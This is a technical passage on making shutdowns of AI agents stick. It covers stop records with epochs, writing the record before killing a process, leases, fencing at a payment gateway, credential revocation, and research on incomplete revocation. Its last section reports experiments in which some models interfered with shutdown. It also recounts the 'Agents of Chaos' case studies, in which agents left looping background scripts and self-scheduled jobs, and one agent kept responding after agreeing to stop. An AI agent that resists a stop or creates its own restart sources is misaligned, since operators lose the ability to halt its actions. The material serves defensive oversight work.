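Scope is the field most likely to be too narrow. A record that identifies only one run doesn't cover the same work in a new run, which is the same gap that a cancellation in SoundGate has. The scope should describe the work in terms that stay the same after a restart, such as the agent's name, the supplier or the invoice number. It should also cover any helper agents that could finish the job.

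An operator who stops an agent with a signal can't include their name or a reason. A harness that receives a separate stop request, of the kind Joshi describes, can copy both from the request into the record. If it receives only a signal, the operator has to write the record separately.

The time is useful to people but unreliable for deciding which of two decisions came later, because clocks on different machines differ slightly. Sharma and Shah treat each timestamp as an interval, the recorded time plus or minus the possible clock error. If two intervals overlap, the timestamps can't establish the order, and the system needs other evidence, such as a counter.

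The epoch is a counter that rises whenever someone renews or withdraws the agent's authority. Suppose the invoice agent has been running under epoch 7. The operator's stop raises the epoch to 8, and permission to start again would raise it to 9. A program that finds two conflicting records follows the one with the higher epoch, whatever their timestamps. This works only if one place issues all the numbers, since two operators using separate databases could both issue an 8.

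The condition for lifting a stop is partly for people and partly for software. The harness may not be able to check whether a supplier has confirmed its bank details, but it can keep the agent stopped until it finds a new permission with a higher epoch. A later section covers who may issue that permission. An engineer repairing what looks like a crash should at least find a record that the agent was stopped deliberately.

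### Write the record before killing the process

Stopping an agent takes at least two steps, writing the record and killing the process, and a failure can occur between them. Suppose an operator's script kills the agent first, and the machine running the script fails before the record is written. Because no record exists, every restart source treats the agent's death as a crash, and one of them restarts it.

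Recording the stop before killing the agent is safer than killing it first, whether the script's machine or the agent's machine fails between the two steps. If the script's machine fails, the agent is still running and may still do harm, but a colleague can see the decision and finish the shutdown. If the agent then dies for any other reason, the record keeps it from starting work again. If the agent's machine fails, the agent stops with it, and its replacement finds the record and does not start work.

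Killing an agent before writing the stop record can fail even when every machine works. A supervisor such as systemd can restart the agent within a second, before the person who killed it has time to open another window and record the stop, so the new process finds no stop recorded.

If the script records the stop before killing the process, the agent keeps acting until the write finishes. The write usually takes milliseconds, but the database may be slow or unreachable during an incident. If the write hasn't succeeded within a short, fixed time, the script should kill the process anyway and keep trying to write. Until the write succeeds, the operator should assume that automatic recovery will restart the agent, and should watch for the restart.

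Kubernetes uses the same order when it removes a pod. According to KEP-3329, the component removing the pod writes the `DisruptionTarget` entry before it sends the delete request. If the component fails after writing the entry but before sending the request, the pod keeps running with a false entry. The scheduler may later choose a different pod, so a cleanup program removes the entry if the pod is not deleted within about two minutes. The engineers accepted the small remaining risk because a false entry causes, at worst, one unnecessary retry.

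A cleanup program should not remove a stop record when the agent is still running. If the agent is running two minutes after the stop was recorded, the record is correct and the kill did not take effect. Removing the record would cancel the operator's decision because of a technical fault. The program should instead repeat the kill or call a person.

To make an unfinished stop visible, the record can pass through two states, "stop requested" before the kill and "stop confirmed" once someone has checked that the agent is down. The harness should not start the agent in either state. Kubernetes handles failed Jobs similarly. It records an interim condition, `FailureTarget`, then releases the Job's pods for deletion, and only then records the final condition, `Failed`. If the controller crashes partway through, the interim condition preserves the decision to fail the Job, even if the pods that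 justified it are gone.

The write must also finish before the kill. Joshi distinguishes handing a record to the operating system from forcing it onto the storage device. A record held only in the operating system's memory survives if the process that wrote it ends, but a power cut can destroy it. An operator who writes a marker file and then switches off the machine could lose the file, so the script should force it to disk first.

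### A restart that reads the old record

Even when the operator writes to the record first, a restart that began slightly earlier can still go ahead. Suppose one of the invoice agent's replicas has crashed, and its replacement reads the record just as the operator decides to stop the agent.

| Time | Replacement replica | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 10:05:00.0 | Reads the record: epoch 7, may run | |
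| 10:05:00.1 | | Writes the stop: epoch 8 |
| 10:05:00.2 | | Kills the replicas on the list of running copies |
| 10:05:00.3 | Joins the list and takes an invoice | |

The record was correct when the replacement checked it, but the stop arrived before the replacement acted on it. A second check just before the replacement takes an invoice would shorten this gap, but the stop could still arrive between that check and the next step.

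The company can close this gap by combining the check and the registration into one atomic operation, which the database carries out as a whole or not at all. The database adds the replacement to the list of running copies only if the epoch is still 7. If the operator's stop arrived first, the epoch is 8, so the database rejects the registration and the replacement does no work. If the registration arrived first, the replacement is on the list before the stop takes effect.

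The operator's script then has to write the stop, read the list of running copies, and kill every copy on it, in that order. If it read the list before writing the stop, a copy could register in between and avoid being killed. The database also has to process the stop and each registration as if one finished before the other began. Some databases let two simultaneous transactions succeed if they change different rows, even when one relied on a row that the other was changing. Keeping the epoch and the list in the same row prevents this, as does locking the epoch's row during registration.

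A replica that registered just before the stop can still act until the kill reaches it. If its machine has lost contact with the operator, the kill may never arrive. The atomic check prevents new starts after the stop, but blocking a replica that is already running requires the leases and fences described in the next section.

The check also has to use the current record and not an old copy. Coleman (2018), in *Use of resourceVersion=0 in reflectors for initial sync breaks pod safety*, described how Kubernetes could revive a deleted pod by reading outdated information:

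1. Kubernetes deletes a pod from machine 1 during an update and starts its successor, with the same name, on machine 2.
2. The kubelet on machine 1 crashes, restarts and requests the list of pods it should run.
3. The server that replies has lost contact with the main database, and its cached list dates from before the deletion.
4. The kubelet starts the deleted pod while the successor is running on machine 2.

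Coleman concluded that a component's first read after a restart has to be a live quorum read, which a majority of the database's copies confirm. He feared that the simplest fix would reduce the largest workable Kubernetes cluster from 5,000 machines to about 1,000. Kubernetes' *KEP-2340* explains why these reads put so much load on the server. In a cluster of 5,000 machines with 30 pods each, the server has to fetch all 150,000 pods from the database to find the 30 that one machine needs. The same proposal notes that the issue stayed open because components still accepted cached data for their first list. Controllers that have been running for a while can also have out-of-date information. Kubernetes' *KEP-5647* puts the delay at milliseconds to minutes, and proposes that a controller detect when its information is too old and wait until it has caught up.

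A stop record avoids most of this overhead because the harness reads only one small entry at each start. The company can therefore read the live record every time and has little reason to cache it. Sharma and Shah likewise suggest that a withdrawal of permission may need stronger guarantees of freshness than data such as a provider's response times.

### When the record is unreadable

If the stop service is down when an agent restarts, or its reply is damaged, the harness cannot tell whether a stop is in force but still has to decide whether to start the agent.

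The argument for letting agents start while the stop service is down is that blocking them all can turn a small fault into a large one. After a power failure, every agent in the company may need to restart at the same time as the service. If the service depends on another program that needs its approval to start, neither will ever start. Because deliberate stops are rare, most of the blocked agents would have been allowed to run.

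However, an unreadable record may itself be a sign of a stop. An operator who can't kill an agent may cut its network connection, which also cuts it off from the stop service. If the harness treats losing contact with the service as permission to restart the agent, it will do so even after the operator has used the most drastic stop available. Sharma and Shah state that components must not treat an unreachable control system as permission to bypass it.

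The cost threshold helps here too, but with a different D, because an agent waiting for the stop service is down only until the service returns, not for the 100 minutes an engineer takes to notice a crash. With p = 0.002 and R = 10,000, starting without an answer costs $20 on average. Waiting costs a dollar a minute, so the invoice agent should stay down and keep trying to reach the service if the outage is likely to last less than about 20 minutes. For a longer outage, starting costs less than waiting, unless the lack of an answer makes it more likely that a stop is in force. By then, though, the company can call someone who knows whether one is. R is much smaller for an agent that only drafts replies to customers, so its developer could reasonably let it start at once.

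A local copy of the last record can help if the harness relies on it only to keep the agent stopped when the copy shows a stop. The harness shouldn't start the agent just because the copy shows permission, since the copy may be older than the stop.

Developers also have to distinguish a failed lookup from one that finds no stop. If the service stores only stops, an agent without a stop has no entry, so an error handler that returns an empty result makes a failed lookup look like permission to run. It is safer to always store an entry for every agent, such as "epoch 7, may run". A missing entry is then a fault that someone has to investigate.

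### Backups older than the stop

Storing explicit permission doesn't protect against an old backup. Suppose the operator stops the invoice agent on Wednesday at 10:05, and the database's disk fails on Thursday. An engineer restores Tuesday night's backup, which contains "epoch 7, may run". The record is readable and complete, but it is wrong because it predates the stop. Replicas that start on Thursday pass the atomic check, because the epoch they read matches the one in the restored database.

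The restored database can also issue the same epoch number twice. The next decision about the agent will receive epoch 8, although Wednesday's stop already used it. Any program that has received both decisions can no longer determine which is newer.

To guard against this, the stop service can copy each decision to a log outside the database, where it can add entries but not change or delete them. After restoring a backup, the engineer blocks all starts, applies the missing decisions from the log and sets the epoch higher than any in the log. If the log is also lost, the engineer can raise the epoch by a wide margin, for example from 7 to 1,007, and have someone permit each agent again. This is laborious, but database restores are rare and already need a person.

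Restoring other backups can bring back stopped work even when the stop record is intact. A restored workflow engine may show a terminated payment as still open, and a restored disk image of the agent's machine won't contain a marker file written the day after the image was taken. The central record still protects the company if it covers the work itself and not just the identifier of one run.

### Tombstones that expire

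Databases that keep several copies of their data mark deleted items with tombstones, much as OpenClaw marks sessions that it must not recover. Without a tombstone, the repair process would treat the missing item as a loss, and an operator needs a stop record for the same reason. *Epidemic Algorithms for Replicated Database Maintenance* (1989), a report from Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, describes the problem in a network of several hundred sites. If one site deletes an item without leaving a marker, the other sites send their old copies back. The report's remedy was a "death certificate", a timestamped marker that spreads like ordinary data and removes the old copies it reaches.

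Most databases discard these markers, called tombstones, after a set time, because a database with many deletions would otherwise fill up with deleted data and tombstones (ScyllaDB, 2022). A copy of the data that has been unreachable for longer than that can then bring the deleted item back.

This can happen in Cassandra, a database that keeps its data on several machines. Apache Cassandra's *Tombstones* gives a default grace period of ten days (864,000 seconds), after which routine maintenance may remove the tombstone. Suppose the invoice company keeps its payment orders in Cassandra on machines A, B and C, and an operator deletes a fraudulent order.

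| Day | Event | A and B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | C loses its connection | Order | Order |
| 1 | The operator deletes the order | Order with tombstone | Order |
| 11 | The grace period ends | Order with tombstone | Order |
| 12 | Maintenance removes the order and its tombstone | Nothing | Order |
| 14 | C returns and a repair compares the machines | Order | Order |

On day 14, A and B have no record of the order or its deletion, so the repair treats C's copy as data they have lost and copies it back to them. The nightly run then finds an unpaid order and the agent pays it, two weeks after the operator deleted it. If C had returned on day 9 and a repair had run that day, the repair would have copied the tombstone to C and the order would have stayed deleted.

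Administrators can prevent this in several ways. DataStax's *How is data deleted?* advises them to run a repair on a machine after it recovers, and on every table within each grace period. If a machine has been down for longer than the grace period, O'Reilly's *Delete operations* recommends replacing it instead of letting it rejoin. Cassandra also has an option that keeps each tombstone until a repair has covered the data. With that option on, A and B would still have had the tombstone on day 14.

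Slow copying can have the same effect as a long absence. Apache Cassandra's *CASSANDRA-15327* reports that deleted data returned in a production system because copying data to a new machine sometimes took longer than the grace period. The new machine received the tombstone, discarded it when it expired, and then received the old data. The project closed the report as "Won't Fix".

A stop record should last longer than any copy of the work it covers. If a company keeps queue messages for 14 days and backups for 90, but its stop records expire after 30, there are two months in which a restored backup could restart the work. The company can keep every stop record, because even 1,000 stops a year at a kilobyte each take up only about a megabyte.

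Where records do have to expire, the Xerox report describes a compromise. After the normal period, perhaps 30 days, most sites delete the death certificate, but a few randomly chosen sites keep a dormant copy. If an old version of the item appears, a dormant copy becomes active and spreads again. The report estimates that this could extend the protection from 30 days to several years without using more storage. With ten dormant copies, the chance of losing them all is about one in a thousand by the time half of the servers have failed permanently.

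By the time an old certificate is revived, someone may have legitimately restored the item. If the revived certificate received a new timestamp, it would appear newer than the restoration and would cancel it. The report solves this by giving the certificate two timestamps. One controls how the certificate spreads, and the other, which never changes, determines what it cancels.

Epochs do the same for stop records. If an old copy of the operator's stop reappears after someone has permitted the invoice agent to run again, the copy still has epoch 8, so the permission, which has epoch 9, overrides it. This works only if the person who lifts the stop writes a new record. If they just delete the old one, there is no newer record to override the copy, and the agent stops again for a reason that no longer applies.

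## Blocking the actions of a copy that restarts anyway

A stop record protects the invoice company only if everything that starts the agent reads it. A colleague might deploy an old version of the harness that lacks the check, or a forgotten test machine might still run a copy with valid bank credentials. The company therefore needs a second defence that works even after an unwanted restart. If other systems refuse the agent's requests, a copy that restarts can still read invoices and query the model, but it can't pay anyone.

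### Leases: permission that runs out

A lease is permission to act that lapses at a set time unless its holder renews it. *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) proposed the mechanism for file servers. A workstation with a lease on a file could use its local copy of the file without contacting the server each time. Before anyone changed the file, the server had to get the workstation's approval or wait for the lease to expire. If the workstation had crashed or lost its connection, the server could end its rights just by waiting, and a ten-second lease would delay the change by ten seconds at most.

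The same mechanism can stop an agent that no kill command can reach. Suppose the company's stop service grants each replica a 30-second lease, and the harness starts a payment only while its lease is valid. To stop the agent, the operator sets the service to refuse renewals. The lease then expires even on a machine that has lost contact with the company, and the harness there starts no more payments.

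### The longest delay before the last effect

A lease lets the agent keep acting for a while after the operator's decision, but the company can calculate how long. Let L be the length of the lease, ε the most that the agent's clock can fall behind the service's clock during one lease, and A the longest time from the start of an action to its effect. Suppose the service grants its last renewal at time 0 and the operator ends renewals right after.

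1. By the service's clock, the lease expires at time L.
2. If the agent's clock is slow, the harness may treat the lease as valid until L + ε.
3. The harness may start an action just before that moment, and the effect can follow up to A later.

The last effect therefore occurs no later than:

L + ε + A

With a lease of 30 seconds, a clock error of 1 second and a longest action of 20 seconds, the limit is 30 + 1 + 20 = 51 seconds. The harness has to count the lease from when it sent the renewal request, because if it counts from when the reply arrived, a slow reply lengthens the lease.

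In Gray and Cheriton's formula, the holder allows for the clock error instead, by subtracting both that error and the delivery time from the length of the lease. If the 30-second lease took 0.1 seconds to arrive and the clock error was 1 second, the replica would use the lease for only 28.9 seconds. It would then start no action after the service's 30 seconds had passed, and the last effect would occur within 50 seconds.

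The limit fails if the service's clock runs fast, or the agent's clock runs slow, by more than the allowance. The opposite errors only make the agent renew too early. A developer can accidentally make the agent's clock very slow by using Linux's `CLOCK_MONOTONIC`, which doesn't advance while the machine is asleep. A laptop that sleeps overnight could then wake with most of its 30-second lease apparently left. `CLOCK_BOOTTIME` includes the time asleep.

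The 20 seconds for the longest action may be the hardest figure to guarantee. A timeout in the harness may not be enough, because in Khan's tests, actions in some frameworks took effect after they had timed out.

### When the lease service fails

If the lease service goes down, it can't renew any leases, so healthy agents stop as well. A replica that renews every ten seconds has between 20 and 30 seconds left when the outage begins. An outage shorter than 20 seconds does no harm, but a longer one can stop all three replicas, even though nobody decided to stop them.

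A longer lease lets the agent work through longer outages but delays deliberate stops. With a ten-minute lease, the agent could work through an outage of more than nine minutes, but a stopped replica could keep paying suppliers for up to 621 seconds. Wrong payments cost the invoice company far more than a few minutes of downtime, so it should choose the short lease. An agent that only drafts replies could have a one-hour lease.

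Very short leases also create more traffic, but this is rarely a reason to avoid them. Three replicas that renew every ten seconds send only 18 requests a minute in total. Gray and Cheriton estimated that a ten-second lease cut the server's traffic for keeping file copies consistent to a tenth of what it would be if workstations checked before every use, and that longer leases saved little more.

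The service may also lose its list of leases in a crash. Gray and Cheriton suggest that it store only the length of the longest lease it has granted and wait that long before it treats the old leases as expired. An empty list after such a crash doesn't prove that no replica can act.

### Why a lease needs a fence

The 51-second limit assumes that an action takes effect within 20 seconds of starting. But a process can pause for much longer between checking its lease and sending its request. Kleppmann (2016) lists several causes. A programming language's runtime may halt the program to reclaim memory, occasionally for minutes. The machine may be overloaded, or someone may suspend the process by mistake. As with the stop record, checking again just before sending the request shortens the gap but doesn't eliminate it.

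The network can also delay a request that the process sent in time. Kleppmann cites an incident at GitHub in which packets arrived about 90 seconds late. If the invoice agent sent a payment at the last possible moment, 31 seconds after its final renewal, and the network delayed it by 90 seconds, the bank would receive it 121 seconds after that renewal, which is 70 seconds past the calculated limit.

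In Kleppmann's solution, the service that receives a request checks a number issued with the client's lease. In his example, a client obtains a lease with the number 33 and then pauses until the lease has expired. A second client obtains a lease with the number 34 and writes to the storage service. When the first client resumes and sends its write with the number 33, the storage service refuses it because it has already processed a write with the number 34. The numbers have to rise with every lease, because random identifiers wouldn't show which lease is newer. The database etcd comes with two small programs, a client and a storage service, that let developers reproduce the fault and the fix.

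The check at the storage service is a fence, which means that the system being acted on refuses requests from a stopped or outdated holder of authority. The number it compares is an epoch, like the one in the stop record.

For this design to work for deliberate stops, the stop service has to send the new epoch directly to the fence. In Kleppmann's example, the storage service gets the new number from the second client's write. After a deliberate stop there should be no second client, so a fence that relied on such a write would keep accepting the old number.

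The bank in the invoice example is unlikely to check the company's epochs, so the company puts its own payment gateway in front of the bank. The gateway is a small program that holds the only credential the bank accepts and forwards only requests that carry a valid epoch.

| Time | Replica | Payment gateway |
|---|---|---|
| 10:04:58 | Finds its lease valid and prepares a payment under epoch 7 | Accepts epoch 7 |
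| 10:04:59 | Pauses | |
| 10:05:00 | | Receives the operator's stop and stores 8 as the lowest valid epoch |
| 10:07:00 | Resumes and sends the payment with epoch 7 | Refuses the payment |

A payment that arrived at 10:04:59 would still have gone through, because the fence takes effect only when the gateway stores the new number. The gateway must write that number to disk, or it could accept epoch 7 again after a restart.

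A newly started copy might request the latest epoch, so the stop service must not issue one until someone permits the agent to run again, under epoch 9. The service should also sign the numbers it issues, so that an agent can't pass the check by writing "9" in a request. With these rules, work that restarts under a new run identifier has no valid epoch, so the fence blocks it, whereas a cancellation in SoundGate misses it.

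### Node fencing: reboot or off

Fencing means something more drastic in high-availability clusters, which are groups of machines that take over services from one another. According to SUSE's *Configuring Node Fencing in a High Availability Cluster* (2026), the cluster resets or powers off a machine that has failed or whose status is uncertain. Fencing matters when a network fault splits the cluster into groups that can't detect each other, because each group might otherwise run the same service and corrupt the shared data. Red Hat's *Configure Fencing* adds that if a cluster can't stop a service, it forces the whole machine offline so that the service can safely start elsewhere.

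Node fencing ends an agent's process by force, but its purpose is recovery. Red Hat's *Fencing* describes drivers that let the cluster use commands such as `off` and `reboot`. If the cluster reboots the machine that runs the invoice agent, the agent may start again too. If the cluster powers the machine off, that copy stays down, but the cluster may start the agent on another machine. To keep the agent shut down, the operator also has to disable its service in the cluster's configuration, using `pcs resource disable` on Red Hat systems.

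An administrator who wants fenced machines to stay off can easily choose the wrong setting. Red Hat's *Cluster node is rebooted after fencing instead of powering it off* describes a machine that rebooted even though the administrator had set `pcmk_off_action` to `off`. That setting only determines which command the power device receives when the cluster requests "off", and it had no effect because the cluster requests a reboot by default. To make a reboot request switch the machine off, the administrator has to change `pcmk_reboot_action` from `reboot`, which Red Hat lists as the default, to `off`.

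Node fencing does offer a useful rule for any control over an agent. Red Hat says that a fencing device shouldn't depend on the machine it has to stop. It considers a device unsuitable for production if it works by logging in to the machine and issuing a shutdown command. A lease that only the harness checks has the same weakness, because a faulty harness may ignore it, whereas the payment gateway works regardless of the harness's condition.

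SUSE also describes I/O fencing, which locks a machine out of shared storage without switching it off. The payment gateway similarly leaves the agent running but blocks its payments, so the supervisor has nothing to restart and engineers can examine the process.

### What revoking a credential misses

If the company has no gateway in front of a service, it can revoke the credential that the agent uses there. OAuth, a widely used standard for granting programs access, lets a client ask the issuer to invalidate a particular token. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, explain why the agent's authority can survive this:

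- **Derived credentials.** The agent may have used the token to obtain another one. If the invoice agent gave a helper agent its own token for checking bank details, that token may remain valid.
- **Cached permissions.** A service may store the result of its last check. If it rechecks a token every ten minutes, it can accept a revoked token until the next check.
- **Accepted requests.** A service may check the token only when it accepts a request. If the bank accepted a payment on Wednesday morning for execution on Friday, revoking the token on Wednesday afternoon won't necessarily cancel it.

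Short-lived tokens reduce the first two problems. A short-lived token works like a lease, except that the service enforces the expiry. The expiry also limits derived tokens if they are not allowed to outlast the original, and cached permissions if services are not allowed to keep them after the token expires. The accepted payment still goes ahead on Friday unless the operator cancels it with the bank.

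### A worker with authority from two sources

Revocation is harder when agents share workers. Zhu and Wang give an example with two "roots", their term for original grants of authority from which other permissions derive. In the invoice company, one root could be the finance lead's permission to pay suppliers, and the other the personnel department's permission to pay salaries. A shared worker makes both kinds of payment.

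Before the operator stops the invoice agent, the agent places a payment in the shared worker's queue and reserves the money at the bank. The operator then cancels the agent's task, revokes its token and sees its process exit. But the payment is already in the queue, so the worker uses the reserved money to pay the supplier.

Shutting down the shared worker would prevent the payment, but it would also stop the salaries. If the operator leaves the worker alone, it may complete the supplier's payment under its authority to pay salaries. Zhu and Wang therefore propose a procedure that withdraws one root and leaves the other in force:

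1. A central ledger retires the root's current epoch, so no one can issue or extend permissions under it. The ledger also saves a list of the messages that systems have already passed to one another under that epoch.
2. Each provider, such as the bank or a queue service, installs a fence against the old epoch. It then issues a receipt for every outstanding request that it accepted before the fence was in place.
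3. Each message on the list must reach exactly one recorded outcome. The recipient accepted it, a fence refused it, or it expired.
4. The shared worker may continue a task only by switching it, in one indivisible step, to a current grant that is sufficient without the withdrawn root. Work that needs both roots can't switch.
5. A separate program checks the providers' signed reports and gives a verdict.

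The message list is necessary because two reports can both be correct and still omit the same message. For example, a queue may report that it has nothing to send just before it sends a payment, and the bank may report that it has received nothing just before the payment arrives.

The fences are necessary because changing the ledger doesn't block permissions the agent already has. A request that reaches the bank after the operator's decision but before the bank's fence is in place can still succeed. The procedure allows this but requires the bank to account for the payment with a receipt.

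### Three verdicts instead of two

A display that shows only "running" or "stopped" has no place for a provider that doesn't answer. Zhu and Wang use three verdicts:

| Verdict | Meaning | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Quiescent | Complete evidence shows that the withdrawn root can't cause another protected action | Every gateway refuses epoch 7, and every earlier payment has a receipt |
| Not quiescent | The evidence identifies something that can still act or has acted after a fence | A queued payment under epoch 7 has no recorded outcome |
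| Indeterminate | Evidence is missing, outdated or contradictory | The bank doesn't answer a query about scheduled payments |

If one report shows a live payment, that is enough for a verdict of "not quiescent", even if another report is missing. Any verdict other than "quiescent" can change to "quiescent" only with new evidence, however much time passes. A "quiescent" verdict doesn't mean that every process has ended or that anyone has reversed the earlier payments.

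The third verdict, "indeterminate", matters most during an outage, when an operator may mistake a lack of response for a successful shutdown. The verdict also determines the operator's next step, which is to find and end a known piece of work if the verdict is "not quiescent", or to obtain the missing evidence or isolate the provider if it is "indeterminate".

### Tests of the root procedure

Zhu and Wang tested a small version of their system on 17 cases, using a file on one machine as the ledger and harmless records in place of real actions. In the central comparison, a worker had already scheduled an action when the controller tried to stop it.

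| Response | Cases | Did the late action go through? |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledged cancellation only | 2 | Yes, in both |
| Retired epoch without a fence | 1 | Yes |
| Retired epoch with a fence | 2 | No |
| The same, with a restart after the fence | 1 | No |
| The same, with a process that had loaded the old state | 1 | No |

The comparison supports putting the fence at the receiving system, since retiring the epoch alone did not affect the scheduled action. All 17 cases had the outcomes the researchers had registered in advance. A separately written checker agreed with all 17 and rejected all 44 altered traces. The researchers had recalculated the checksums in those traces, so the checker had to find the inconsistency in the events themselves.

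These results show that the program works as designed in the cases its designers chose. No real bank, queue service or agent platform was involved, so the results don't show how well existing services could support the program.

The researchers' proof that the procedure never wrongly declares a root quiescent covers more than the 17 cases, but it relies on nine assumptions. These include that every new permission passes through the ledger, that every protected action passes through a fence, and that no one can forge the signed reports. The company also needs a complete list of the systems that the agent's work can reach. In Zhu and Wang's model, the result is "indeterminate" if a listed system doesn't answer, but the procedure can't detect a missing answer from a system that nobody listed. The forgotten test machine from the start of this section is safe only if its payments have to pass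 through a fence too.

### When one gateway misses the revocation

A company may have many gateways, and each has to receive the news that a permission has ended. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, divide this into six stages:

| Stage | What has happened |
|---|---|
| C0 | The issuer has recorded the revocation |
| C1 | The sender has stored a notice for delivery |
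| C2 | The receiver has acknowledged the notice |
| C3 | The receiver has verified and stored the notice |
| C4 | Every gateway has installed the refusal and confirmed it |
| C5 | No blocked action has taken effect during a set observation period |

The first four stages show progress, but they look the same whether or not the gateways ever receive the notice. Liu and colleagues demonstrated this on 16 cloud machines. Each of two receivers was set up to pass revocations to four gateways, and a network rule blocked only the link from one receiver to its gateways. That receiver acknowledged and stored every notice, but of the 225 calls in total, its four gateways let through all 112 assigned to them, and all 112 took effect.

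The result was the same in all 30 repetitions, and in another 30 on a second set of machines. When the researchers restored the link, the gateways refused all 225 calls. The share of calls that went through, just under half, reflects how the researchers divided the calls, so it does not measure how often such faults occur in practice.

To find out whether the fault was specific to their own gateways, the researchers repeated the test with Open Policy Agent, an independent program that decides whether to allow a request. They ran two of these policy engines and cut off updates to one after the receiver had stored the revocation. That engine allowed all 112 of its calls, which all took effect, while the other refused all 113 of its calls. An operator who tested only the engine that still received updates would have concluded that the revocation had worked.

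Liu and colleagues also ran an unmodified AI agent on ten file and database tasks, twice each in each condition. They revoked its permission during its first tool call. When the revocation reached every gateway, the agent made 31 further calls and the gateways refused them all. When one part of the system missed the revocation, all 344 of the agent's further calls went through, and 145 of them changed files or data. The agent chose its own calls, so the two totals aren't a controlled comparison. It completed few of the tasks, but it could change data without completing a task.

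Even confirmation from every gateway doesn't prove that a revocation is complete. In a check of eight prepared cases, only one of which was a completed revocation, a rule that declared success at C3 was wrong in seven cases, and a rule that declared success at C4 was wrong in five. Those five included cases where actions had already taken effect and cases without enough evidence to rule that out. The researchers' full rule, which also requires C5, made no errors, though they had designed it with these cases in mind. Under this rule, a violation stays on record even if the gateway later confirms the revocation, because a late confirmation doesn't undo an action such as a payment.

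### Getting the revocation to every gateway

Sending the notice again doesn't always help. In tests by Liu and colleagues, the identity server Keycloak treated a notice as delivered once the receiver acknowledged it. If the receiver then failed to forward the notice, it couldn't get another copy by asking Keycloak for pending notices. Repair has to begin when a gateway's confirmation is missing, and the gateway needs another way to read the revocation, such as a shared log.

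The researchers compared several delivery methods in a simulation with 1,000 gateways. In the simulation, an operator withheld notices from a fifth of the gateways. The table gives averages per gateway.

| Method | Revoked calls allowed | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Regularly reading a shared log | 50.5 | 6.0 |
| Direct notices with an independent repair route | 0.9 | 8.0 |

When the operator withheld notices from half the gateways, the repair method still let through only 1.7 revoked calls per gateway. But it needed 9.5 messages, more than the limit of 8.1 that the researchers had set beforehand. For the invoice company, a few extra messages would be far less harmful than 50 wrong payments.

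A gateway can also check with a central service before every call and refuse the call if it gets no answer. In the same simulation, this reduced availability for legitimate calls by a fifth and required 600 messages per gateway. As with a short lease, healthy agents stop whenever the central service is unreachable. The company could limit these interruptions by requiring the check only for payments and letting the agent read invoices without it.

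### Services that cannot be shown to be closed

Some outside services offer no way to tell whether an agent's earlier requests can still take effect. Suppose the invoice agent used a supplier's website to authorise a card payment "when the goods ship". The website doesn't list pending authorisations, can't block them by epoch and gives them no expiry date. After stopping the agent, the operator can't tell from the website whether it has discarded the authorisation or will charge the card next month.

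Zhu and Wang prove that no procedure can reliably distinguish two such cases from the available evidence, so the verdict must remain "indeterminate". The operator could resolve it with a query that lists pending requests, a fence that blocks them, or an expiry date that the service enforces. If requests expire after 14 days, for example, the operator could wait 14 days plus an allowance for clock error. Without any of these three mechanisms, the operator could cancel the card so that the bank acts as the fence, but this works only if the bank also refuses charges that the supplier has already had authorised.

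## When the agent can start itself again

An orchestrator or a queue can restart an agent that does nothing to bring itself back. But an agent that can run commands and create schedules can also add restart sources of its own, and in experiments some models have interfered with a shutdown. Suppose the operator stops the invoice agent on Wednesday and finds it paying a supplier on Thursday. There are three possible explanations:

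| Explanation | Invented example | Motive required |
|---|---|---|
| The infrastructure revived the agent | An engineer's nightly schedule started a run at 02:00 | None |
| The agent had created a restart source as part of its task | On Monday a supplier asked for payment on Thursday, so the agent scheduled a job for that day | Only to finish the task |
| The agent acted against the stop | The agent learned of the stop and changed a setting so that it would run again | To continue despite the stop |

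When systemd restarts a killed agent, the restart isn't evidence about the model, because systemd would also restart a model that obeys every instruction to stop. Likewise, an experiment in which models resist shutdown doesn't measure how often restart policies undo a stop. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) draws a similar line between activity that continues elsewhere after a stop and a system that circumvents the stop.

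The operator can often tell the explanations apart by checking who created the restart source and when. If the agent's account created it before anyone decided on the stop, it was probably part of the task. If the account created it after the agent had learned of the stop, someone should investigate. The timing isn't proof, since an agent could have expected a stop and prepared for it.

### An agent that agreed to stop

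*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where an agent's willingness to stop made no difference. For two weeks, twenty researchers tried to make OpenClaw agents fail. The agents ran around the clock on isolated virtual machines, with email, chat, persistent storage and unrestricted command-line access.

One researcher pressed an agent called Ash to leave a chat server. Ash agreed and announced more than a dozen times that it was done responding, but it replied whenever someone new addressed it. Ash had no way to filter incoming messages or halt its own processing, so each message started it again.

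### Background processes that agents leave behind

In another case study, a researcher who didn't own the agents tried four times to draw them into endless work.

| Request | Result |
|---|---|
| Check the file system until nothing changes | Ash finished after about three minutes |
| Keep a timestamp in a file and watch whether it goes out of date | Ash started two background scripts that loop forever |
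| Compare notes with a second agent, Flux | Flux ended the conversation after about six minutes |
| Answer every message from the other agent | The two agents talked for at least nine days, and Flux created a scheduled job to check for new messages indefinitely |

After starting the two scripts, Ash reported "Setup Complete!" The researcher then asked what would happen with ten such files. Ash correctly warned that the processes would waste resources and be hard to kill later, but it left the existing ones running and offered to build a larger version. The scripts came from an ordinary request that had no end condition, and nobody was trying to shut Ash down at the time, so they are not evidence of resistance.

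The scripts and the scheduled job also pose different risks. A script that only updates a file can keep running after the agent stops, but it doesn't restart the agent. A job in OpenClaw's own scheduler gives the agent a new turn, so it can restart the agent. OpenClaw also prompts each agent every 30 minutes by default to follow a checklist, which the agent can edit. An agent can therefore write instructions that it will receive after an operator has cancelled its current run.

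Shapira and colleagues set out to show that such failures can happen, and they don't estimate how often they do. OpenClaw's scheduler was faulty during the study, and many jobs never ran. The agents rarely used schedules to work on their own unless someone told them to. The case study doesn't describe anyone stopping an agent and then checking whether a leftover job restarted it.

Other systems have similar gaps. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026), which compares agents with operating systems, reports that Claude and Gemini leave background processes behind, and that long-lived background tasks have no unified registry or teardown. *Synergy* (2026) describes a general-purpose agent that is deliberately designed to start again later. The agent stores an agenda of items, each triggered by a time or an event, and a triggered item becomes a full agent session. Ending the current session wouldn't by itself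 remove the items still on the agenda.

Whether a leftover process survives a stop depends on where it runs. By default, `systemctl stop` ends every process in the service's control group, the set of processes that systemd tracks together, including background scripts that the agent started normally. A job that the agent scheduled with cron runs outside that group and survives. Deleting a Kubernetes pod likewise ends everything inside it, but not a CronJob that the agent created through the cluster's API.

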